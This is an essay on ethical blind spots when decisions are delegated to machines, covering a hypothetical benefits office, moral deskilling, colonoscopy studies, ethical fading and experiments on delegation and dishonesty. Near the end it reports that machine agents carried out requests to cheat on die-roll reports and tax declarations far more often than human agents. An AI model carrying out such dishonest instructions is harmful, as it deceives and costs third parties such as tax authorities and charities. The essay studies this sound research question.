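# Ethical and social blind spots when decisions are gradually handed to machines

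## How decisions pass from people to machines, and what can go unseen

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that people used to make on their own, such as who gets a welfare payment, a loan or a job interview. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. Many systems apply fixed rules that an official could work through by hand, while others estimate a risk from past cases. Organisations adopt them to save time and money and to treat similar cases consistently, and adoption is rising. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that, in countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier.

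An organisation can hand a decision to machines all at once, or step by step while its own people stay formally in charge. The gradual route raises the worry that those people may stop seeing how the decisions affect others.

Delegation here means letting a machine do part or all of the work of making a decision that a person used to make. An overseer is anyone answerable for the delegated decisions, including the clerk who reviews single cases, the manager who runs the system, and the regulator or legislature above them. It matters which overseer is meant, because a clerk may know something that the minister never learns. Discretion is an official's freedom to depart from the usual outcome because of the facts of a case.

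A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can overrule, what the machine proposes. Someone who approves every proposal without reading it meets that definition. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, therefore uses a stricter standard. It counts oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions, and as effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

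A blind spot is a morally or socially important consequence that an overseer could once have noticed but no longer does because of delegation to a machine. This definition excludes harms that no official could ever have known about, which are cases of ordinary ignorance. It also excludes oversights that delegation did not cause. For example, if staff stop reading letters because a manager halves the time allowed for each case, the manager's cut is responsible. The overseer need not have actually noticed the consequence before delegation, since an official can have all the relevant facts and still overlook it.

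A blind spot is also different from a biased output. Suppose a lender's software turns down applicants from one district at twice the rate of equally creditworthy applicants elsewhere, and a manager has the table of refusals in front of her. The output is biased, and she may do wrong by leaving it alone, but she can see the bias. There can also be a blind spot without a biased output, as when software applies one rule identically to everyone, without arithmetic errors, while the rule ruins people whose circumstances nobody looks at any more. An auditor who checked only that the software treated identical files identically would find nothing wrong.

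### A benefits office in five stages

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month and employs five caseworkers. Under one of its rules, the office closes any application if the applicant doesn't answer a letter within 14 days. Forty of the month's applicants live in a hostel where post sits in the warden's office for a week or more, and 12 of them answer late. Of the other 960 applicants, 48 answer late.

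| Stage | Files a person reads | Who meets applicants | What no longer reaches anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A caseworker decides alone | 1,000 | Caseworkers meet all 1,000 | Nothing that an applicant tells the office |
| 2. Software suggests an answer | 1,000, each with a suggestion at the top | Caseworkers meet 400 | What the other 600 would have said across a desk |
| 3. Software sets the default | 250 in full, 750 as a one-screen summary | Caseworkers meet 60 | Letters and notes attached to the 750 |
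| 4. Staff read only flagged files | 50 | No one; caseworkers telephone some of the 50 | Anything in the other 950 files that the software does not process |
| 5. Managers see only monthly totals | None | No one | Every individual circumstance |

At the first stage, each caseworker reads 200 files and meets 200 people. When a hostel resident who missed the deadline explains the problem with his post, the caseworker may use her discretion to keep his application open, or she may refuse because she is tired or dislikes him. Either way, someone with the power to act on his explanation has heard it.

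The office then buys software that processes the typed form and proposes an outcome. The caseworkers still read every file and make the decision, but they now see the proposed outcome first. Most proposals look settled, so the caseworkers no longer invite every applicant and meet only the 400 they feel unsure about. The entry "No reply within fourteen days" gives them little reason to feel unsure, so they are unlikely to invite an applicant whose form contains it.

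Police in Durham, in the north of England, used this kind of arrangement from 2017. Their tool rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the rating. The EDPS adopts the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person signs the decision but accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, because the officers may have looked at the case and thought the rating correct.

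The third stage can look like a minor administrative change. The software's proposal now takes effect after two working days unless a caseworker changes it, and only those who change it must type a reason. Bader's article for the World Economic Forum describes the same position in business, where a recruiter approves a shortlist after software has ranked the candidates, filtered the evidence and put one option first. Although this part of the article is opinion unsupported by a study, it identifies what the caseworkers have lost. They still have the authority to choose, but less control over how the choice is framed.

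People may also have a formal right to overrule a machine but find it hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

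At the fourth stage the staff see only the files the software flags, which in this office are the 50 whose typed answers contradict one another. The criteria for flagging therefore matter a great deal. The EDPS discusses a welfare-eligibility system of this kind and wants it to pick out cases that fit no predefined criteria, such as hardship that no document proves, and pass them to a person. It also warns against assuming that the system will do so, since a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the case over. The hostel resident is in a worse position, because his case is not uncertain on the data the software holds. A letter went out, fourteen days passed and no answer came, so a better measure of uncertainty would not help him.

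By the fifth stage, the software also decides the flagged files, by requiring another document, and the caseworkers have moved to other jobs. The manager receives a one-page report each month: 1,000 applications, 700 granted, 240 refused and 60 closed for lack of a reply. She received monthly totals at the first stage too, but back then five people in the office had met the applicants and could explain the numbers to her. Applicants can still appeal, but only those who know this will do so, and each appeal arrives as a single case, perhaps months later.

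Both ethical and social consequences have dropped out of view. An ethical consequence is a wrong to one person, such as a man losing the money he lives on because a warden was slow with the post. A social consequence is a pattern across many people that no single file shows. Here the rule closes 30% of applications from the hostel and 5% of all others, but the manager's page shows 6% for the whole month, which looks unremarkable.

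Anyone who meets the man can discover the wrong done to him, but meeting people one at a time doesn't reveal the pattern. Even at the first stage, each caseworker would have met only two or three late repliers from the hostel in a month and might have put this down to bad luck. An analyst who sorted the closures by address would find the pattern in minutes, if it occurred to her to look. So the software that removed the interviews also produced records in which someone could find a harm that the interviews might have missed.

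### Early warnings from Wiener and Weizenbaum

These worries go back to the first decades of computing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His evidence included checkers (draughts) programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

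Speed explains little of the problem in the benefits office, since a fourteen-day rule is slow and the software that applies it doesn't learn. Another of Wiener's comparisons, to locomotor ataxia, fits better. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Likewise, the manager at the fifth stage could have the rule suspended this afternoon, but she has no information that would make her want to.

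Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that Wiener's prediction had already come true. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) observes that teams of programmers build large systems over many years, and that most of the programmers have left by the time the system comes into use. Decisions then rest on "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and nobody dares to change the rules much for fear of stopping the whole system. Weizenbaum compared the policy makers who relied on such systems to a bomber pilot who never sees the village he burns, but thought their case was worse because responsibility had disappeared altogether. He was thinking of target selection in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon. He asserted the point about responsibility more than he demonstrated it.

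Later critics remember Weizenbaum for the distinction he drew between calculating and judging in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) describes a computer's decision as "a logical process which could have only one outcome". The Social Science Research Council's short guide to the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, contrasts deciding, which a programmer can ultimately reduce to steps, with choosing, which comes from judgement and can take in things such as emotions that have no place in a formula. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in some court cases or psychiatric assessments, but objected that it would always do so on grounds no human being ought to accept, so better software would not answer his objection. He argued that people should not give computers work that called for wisdom,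 because nobody knew how to make them wise.

A more awkward objection to Weizenbaum's distinction between judgement and calculation is that officials calculate too. A clerk who closes the hostel resident's file because the fourteen days are up uses no more judgement than the program would. Weizenbaum knew this. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum borrowed Hannah Arendt's remark about human policymakers, who "did not judge; they calculated". His distinction therefore identifies a loss only in offices where somebody was already exercising judgement. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a 1977 report, found that computers in large organisations turned policy questions into technical ones and left less room for independent judgement. It added that the same technology could in principle support quite different ways of organising work, and it looked for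 the explanation in the development of bureaucracy.

Weizenbaum also wrote, in a passage reproduced by the online magazine Edge, that once people have built a computer thoroughly into an organisation, they cannot take it out without fatally damaging the whole, so bringing one in may be "an irreversible commitment". The benefits office could have switched the software off at the second stage, but at the fifth it would have to hire five caseworkers and find someone to teach them the job.

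### Four views and three disputes

Later writers have developed these worries in three ways. Some argue that people who stop making decisions lose, through lack of practice, the ability to notice and judge what is morally at stake, which they call moral deskilling. Others argue that delegation makes it easier for those in charge not to know what is being done, so they can plausibly deny, to themselves or to others, that they asked for any wrong that results. A third group argues that the institution loses the people who used to notice harm and object to it. Other writers dispute all three views, arguing that machines reveal harms that human judgement hid, because an investigator can examine a written rule and a record of its results far more easily than a caseworker's reasoning.

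The four disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether a harm is harder to notice when the change that causes it is made in small steps rather than all at once. The second is whether the machine or the policy it carried out was to blame in two well-documented benefit scandals. The third is whether human reviewers notice the machine's errors or show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence.

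## The view that people who stop deciding lose moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor set out the idea of moral deskilling in 2015, as Green notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*. She borrowed the word "deskilling" from sociologists who had studied what happened to machinists and other craft workers when machines took over the parts of the job that took years to learn. She argued that people could lose moral skills in much the same way.

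Most of what went wrong in the benefits office came from missing information. By the fourth stage nobody heard the hostel resident explain why his reply was late. Moral deskilling would be a separate loss, because a deskilled caseworker could read his explanation and still fail to see it as a reason to keep his application open.

### From practice to practical wisdom

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people become good at moral judgement the way they become good at building houses or playing the lyre, by practising. A new caseworker can learn the fourteen-day rule in a minute, but she has to see many applicants before she can tell a man who is ashamed that he can't read the form from a man who is stalling, or sense when one more question would humiliate someone. She learns this by making judgements, seeing how they turn out and adjusting.

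Vallor argues that moral skill matters because practical wisdom depends on it. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what is important in a particular situation and act well on it. Rules can't replace it, since somebody has to recognise that a case falls under a rule or deserves an exception. Moral skill isn't enough by itself, since a con artist may read people well in order to rob them. But a well-meaning person who lacks the skill can do harm without noticing.

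Once software makes the decisions, the caseworker no longer gets practice making judgements and learning from them, so Vallor expects her to become a worse judge over time. This is a problem for oversight because the organisation still relies on her to notice when the machine does something wrong, even though she no longer does the work that taught her how.

The argument holds only if delegation removes enough of the practice that builds moral skill. When a program adds up an applicant's income, the caseworker loses practice at arithmetic but may have more time to listen. She loses practice at moral judgement if the program also decides whether his excuse is good enough.

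One of Vallor's examples is automated weapons. A soldier may have to decide whether a figure on a roof is a fighter or a child, whether an attack would kill too many bystanders for what it would gain, or whether to hold fire at some risk to himself. Armies teach the rules for such decisions, but soldiers also learn by making them and watching their officers make them. If weapons choose and attack targets on their own, that learning stops. Twenty years later, the officers who decide when to release the weapons and call them off will have risen through the ranks without making such decisions themselves. This would be true even if the weapons broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, so anyone who counted only the weapons' mistakes would miss it.

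Vallor also discusses social robots, including those that help look after old people. Caring for someone who can't say what he needs teaches patience and attention, and relatives who leave most of the care to a robot learn less of both. But a woman who has lifted her father out of bed every morning for three years may be too tired to be kind to him. A robot that did the lifting could leave her with the energy to sit and talk.

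Vallor therefore thinks that technology can build moral skill as well as erode it, although she doubts that commercial and cultural pressures currently favour the better outcome. Green suggests that AI could filter out distractions and highlight ethical issues that a person might miss, provided that it left the decision to her. The benefits office could use the same records to build a program that, instead of closing a late application, adds a note to the file explaining that the applicant lives in a hostel and that hostel residents often reply late. A new caseworker who saw that note two or three times a month would soon learn what her predecessors learned slowly, if at all.

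### The hardest cases and the least recent practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in automated industrial plants three decades before Vallor wrote. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator spends most of the time watching the plant and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because the situation is unusual, yet the operator has had less recent practice than before automation.

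Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on what they had learned then. Their successors would lack that experience. If the same is true of moral skill, an organisation might see no decline for years and then lose a great deal of it when its older staff retire.

In the benefits office, her description best fits the third stage, where the caseworkers intervene rarely, and in unusual cases. At the fourth stage, each of the five caseworkers handles about ten contradictory files a month instead of 200 files of every kind. A caseworker may well get more practice at difficult cases than before, with more time for each, but she no longer sees the ordinary applicants who make an odd one stand out.

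One possible remedy, borrowed from aviation, is to leave the hard cases to people. Green says that airlines and pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and keep takeoff and landing, which demand the most skill, in human hands. He compares this with morality, where most people avoid theft and violence without much thought and need their skill for the hard situations. But pilots know when a landing is coming, while a hard moral case can look like the easiest sort, as the hostel resident's file does. An office would need much of the skill it was trying to preserve to recognise which cases to leave to people.

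### From making decisions to receiving them

John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, worries about people's willingness to act as well as their ability. In philosophical terms, adults are normally both moral agents, who can act and answer for what they do, and moral patients, whom others can wrong or benefit. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), Danaher argues that as machines take over more of what people do, people will live less as agents and more as patients, receiving outcomes they had little part in choosing.

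A manager at the fifth stage could have excellent moral judgement and still treat her monthly report like a weather report, as something she has to plan around. A course in ethics might restore a skill she had lost through disuse, but it wouldn't necessarily make her feel responsible for doing something about the 60 closed applications.

People who delegate one decision often use the time saved to make others, and someone who no longer sorts forms may take up a cause or raise a family. Danaher's argument therefore depends on machines taking over decisions in much of life at once, including work, government and personal relationships. It is weaker as a prediction about a single office whose staff still make their own decisions outside work.

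### How often people hand over value judgements

Willingness is easier to study than skill, because people who ask a machine for moral guidance leave a record. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models did the rating. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks, including that the user was handing moral judgements to the chatbot.

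A moderate rating meant that the user regularly treated the chatbot as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether he was a good person. A severe rating meant that he did so systematically, and might say he trusted no other ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe, or between 150 and 1,500 in the sample.

Combined figures for the three risks, which also include distorted beliefs and the handing over of personal decisions, varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use. People seem to hand over judgement most often on the most personal questions.

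Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. This is a loose standard, because the model can meet it while rating a conversation severe that a person would call moderate. The order of magnitude is probably more reliable than any exact figure.

Whatever the exact rate, the study can't show a loss of moral skill and doesn't claim to. It measured what happened in single conversations, not whether anyone's abilities had changed. It also notes that people can lose a skill without losing control of their lives, as navigators did when satellite positioning replaced the stars. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she treated her sister badly has noticed a moral question, unlike the manager with her monthly totals, and she may even get practice in moral reasoning if she argues with the answer.

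The findings fit Danaher's worry about willingness better. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, and they appeared to become more common over the year to late 2025. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as later regret. They found some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot and then disowned them, but no clear case of someone whose value judgements had moved away from his own values. Someone this happened to might never notice, so the absence of clear cases is weak reassurance. The users were also seeking advice about their own lives, and an overseer who lets software decide about strangers may behave quite differently.

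### Doctors who had worked with AI

Medicine offers a more direct measurement of skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards.

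The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After they had started using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

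Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors in busier clinics, with a different mix of patients, might find fewer growths whether or not they had ever used the software. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Overwork would explain that figure, but it would also be explained if the doctors had started to look less carefully and the software made up for only part of the loss.

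Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a different design in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size and includes growths other than adenomas.

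| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on "off" days while AI was in use |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI had gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI had gone |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with the AI on. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the result is statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final period, in one case only 14.

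Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may both be right. When researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that leaves the size and duration of any effect unknown. The review doesn't appraise the Norwegian trial.

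If the Polish decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect over-reliance on AI, which may have left the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. If so, they could still recognise an adenoma but were no longer looking as hard for one. An office would need to train caseworkers who had lost the ability to judge, but give those who had only stopped paying attention a reason to start again.

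In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors who leave the search for growths to reliable software can attend to other things, such as whether they have examined the whole surface of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the software is missing or misleading. They want hospitals to schedule periods of work without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice for operators. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

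AI may also help people learn a technical skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that using AI in early training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The result is tentative because they looked back at the records of only six doctors, but it runs against the assumption that beginners have the most to lose.

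### From technical skill to moral skill

Finding an adenoma and recognising an injustice both require noticing something an untrained person would overlook, and people learn to do both from many particular cases. This similarity is the best reason to think that evidence about doctors' ability to spot adenomas is relevant to caseworkers' moral judgment. An important difference is that a doctor can learn from a laboratory test that she was wrong about a growth, while a caseworker has no comparable test to show that she should have believed a client.

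The lack of feedback could make moral deskilling worse than technical deskilling, because no falling detection rate would alert anyone to it. But it also casts doubt on Vallor's assumption that practice builds moral skill. People improve with practice when they find out how they did, and a caseworker who closes an application rarely hears what became of the applicant. Twenty years in the job may have made her wiser or hardened her to excuses. If long practice often hardens people, they have less moral skill to lose by delegating decisions than Vallor supposes.

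Direct research on moral skill would be stronger evidence than any analogy with medicine, but there is little of it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The review describes the literature on moral deskilling as "dominated by conceptual and narrative reviews". It also mentions a few systematic reviews and one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose modest result is consistent with the idea that AI displaces human contact and reflection.

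Žnidarič and colleagues set out to collect only negative effects, so their review can't show whether technology does moral skill more harm than good. Their account of moral deskilling mentions no study that measured professionals' moral judgement before and after a machine took over their decisions, and this gap is more significant because they were looking for harm.

A simple study could test whether people who stop deciding lose moral skill. Researchers could take old case files in which experienced officials had agreed that the usual outcome would be unjust, remove the outcomes and give the files to two groups of caseworkers, one that still decides cases and one that has supervised software for several years. If the supervisors had lost only information, the full file would let them spot the injustice, but if they had lost moral skill, they would still miss it more often than the other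 group. To distinguish lost skill from inattention, the researchers could tell half of each group that every file deserved a careful look.

### Whether people get enough practice elsewhere

Vallor's critics can also reply that work is only a small part of moral life. A caseworker who no longer decides applications still has to settle quarrels between her children, keep promises and decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Green, who shares Vallor's concern, says that most of moral life takes place in everyday dealings with other people. If moral judgement is one general ability, those dealings should maintain it even when machines take over decisions at work.

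Defenders of the deskilling view answer that people learn the judgment a particular job requires by doing that job. A kind and fair-minded woman may not know that a hostel warden can hold back residents' mail for a week, that a man who loses one month's payment can lose his bed, or that applicants with the best excuses are often too embarrassed to give them. Soldiers are the stronger example, because nothing in family life resembles deciding whether to fire on a crowded street.

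The reply succeeds, but it narrows the theory. The theory now predicts only that people who supervise machines will lose their feel for one kind of case, not that they will become morally worse in general. Part of that feel consists of facts that somebody could write down. A caseworker who joined the office at the fourth stage would already have ordinary decency, and a paragraph in her training manual about the warden would supply much of what she lacked. The manual couldn't cover the next problem of that sort, because her colleagues no longer meet the applicants who would tell them about it.

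## The view that delegation makes it easier not to know

The manager at the fifth stage of the benefits office could easily find out about the hostel by asking an analyst to look. But then she would have to reopen cases, explain herself to her superiors and perhaps admit that the rule had been hurting people for years. As long as she doesn't ask, she sees no sign of a problem in her monthly page.

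On this view, delegation leaves overseers able to recognise harm but gives them reasons and ways to avoid looking for it. An overseer may have good moral judgement and see an injustice at once if someone showed it to her.

### How the moral question drops out of a decision

Ethical fading happens when people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and see it as a technical or business matter. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, attribute it to self-deception. They say that euphemisms, the slippery slope, mistakes about causes, and the limits of people's views of themselves all contribute to it.

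All four could occur in the benefits office. The manager's report lists applications "closed for lack of a reply", which sounds milder than people left without money. Each stage of automation differed only a little from the one before. She may blame careless applicants for the closures, although the rule and the hostel warden contributed as much. She thinks of herself as fair, so it doesn't occur to her that her office might be unfair.

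Targets can also make it easier not to know. An opinion piece excerpted in the Mendoza College of Business's *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* argues that people busy with sales quotas or quarterly earnings end up doing or condoning things they would condemn if they noticed them.

Penalties may make matters worse. *Ethical Fading*, an article from the law firm Cooley, quotes researchers on an experiment in which some participants could be fined for breaking an agreement. Those who faced a fine cheated more than those who didn't. The researchers attribute this to the fine making people see a financial decision instead of a moral dilemma. If they are right, a regulator's fines for wrongful closures may only lead the office's managers to budget for them.

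The psychologist Albert Bandura described a more deliberate process, which he called moral disengagement. A person finds a way to switch off the standards that would normally stop her from doing something reprehensible. She might tell herself that she is only following instructions, or that the victims brought it on themselves. Unlike someone for whom the moral question has faded, she is aware of it and has an answer ready.

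Plausible deniability is the ability to say that one did not ask for wrongdoing. A manager can have it whether she arranges it cynically or simply finds that her job provides it.

### The screen as a moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, applied these ideas to computers in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). She used the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface can put between a person and the consequences of their actions. She distinguishes the buffer, which is a screen, a process or an automated recommendation, from moral disengagement, which happens in a person's mind and which the buffer makes easier.

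Part of the distance is physical. Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Refusals rose from 35% when the victim was in another room to 70% when he was close by. Cummings argues that a missile operator 1,000 miles from the target has even less to make him hesitate. She also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning strikes feel like a game.

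People can also come to treat the machine as the decision-maker. Cummings's example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors only to consult it. But she argues that overworked doctors might start to follow it routinely if its predictions were usually right, and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. She cites interviews with 29 computer science students who, despite their training, held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

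None of this tests whether an interface makes people behave worse. Milgram varied the distance between two people without software, and Cummings describes what doctors might tell themselves but cites no cases of doctors doing so. Interfaces can also bring people closer. A drone's camera may show its operator the face of a man an artillery crew would never have seen.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disasters, argues that what designers put on the screen affects what operators "can notice and care about". Benefits software, for example, could show the caseworker how many days an applicant had gone without money, which the old paper form never did.

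### Turning down free information

A moral buffer can arise without anyone wanting it. To find out whether people prefer not to know, researchers need to make information freely available and see whether some people still decline it.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, changed the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money each of two people gets. In their version, the player chooses between two options, A and B, and knows that A pays her more. She doesn't know which option is better for the other person, but she can find out for free before she chooses.

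Many players chose not to find out. Players also chose A more often than in a version that showed everyone both payoffs. So some people cared enough about fairness to give up money when they could see that someone else would otherwise lose out, but not enough to check whether that would happen.

In a comment with the same main title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Embarrassment in front of the researchers is therefore unlikely to account for it.

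The game shows that people can have a motive to look away, but it involves no machine, so it can't show that delegation makes them do so. Looking is also easier in the game than in an office, because the player is given both the question and a way to answer it. The manager would first have to wonder whether some addresses had more closures than others. If she doesn't ask, she may prefer not to know, or she may never have thought of the question.

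### Asking for profit and getting a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation to machines in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. According to a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release of the same title, more than 8,000 people took part.

The first experiments used a common test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll, reports it and earns one cent per point reported. She does this ten times. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

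The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report for them.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each face of the die | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
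| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call the moral cost of cheating. Most people want the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. Someone who turns the dial can get the same money without stating the lie, because she asks only for profit, a respectable goal, and the program produces the false reports.

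The 15% honesty rate is close to what chance would produce, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and people turning it at random would have landed there about 14% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because they didn't know what it would do. But random choices would also have put only about 14% of participants at the profit end, and the Max Planck figures imply that more than a quarter chose it. The main results also held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

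Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected and that vagueness can't explain. People may find it easier to order a lie than to tell one, and easier to decide once, in advance, than to lie ten times with the true number on the screen. The 95% is probably somewhat high, because participants saw the rolls on a computer, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private.

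The evidence for the moral cost itself is indirect. The researchers asked participants afterwards about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, but couldn't draw a clear conclusion from the answers.

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. Among those who delegated, the shares of honest people were much the same as before. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. People used deniability when they had it, but there was no sign that they sought it out. A vague interface would therefore be most worrying when somebody else chooses it, as when a supplier sells an office a program whose only setting is a target.

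### The same request to a person and to a machine

People now instruct many AI systems in ordinary sentences that could also be given to a person, which allows a fairer comparison. In a third set of experiments, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one version for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Participants said they had intended about a quarter of the instructions to ask for at least some cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

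A fourth set of experiments used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, though it might still matter a good deal to a tax authority. Independent readers of the instructions couldn't detect it.

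These results limit what can be concluded from the die-roll figures. The fall from 95% to 15% compares acting in person with setting a goal for a machine. It doesn't show that people are more tempted when they delegate to a machine than to a subordinate, and long before computers existed, managers told staff to hit a number without asking how they would do it. Research on advice suggests the same. A *Replication Report* recomputed the results of a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, in which advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it by about 15%. Telling people whether the advice came from an AI system or a human made no difference.

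Machine and human agents did differ in how they responded to the request. In the die-roll task, 93% of machine agents carried out instructions to cheat fully, compared with 42% of human agents. For taxes, the figures were 61% and 26%. The humans could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so many of them gave up money by refusing. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people.

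A manager who wants something done without quite asking for it therefore takes a risk with human staff, because some will refuse and make her realize what she asked for. The machines in these experiments seldom did this.

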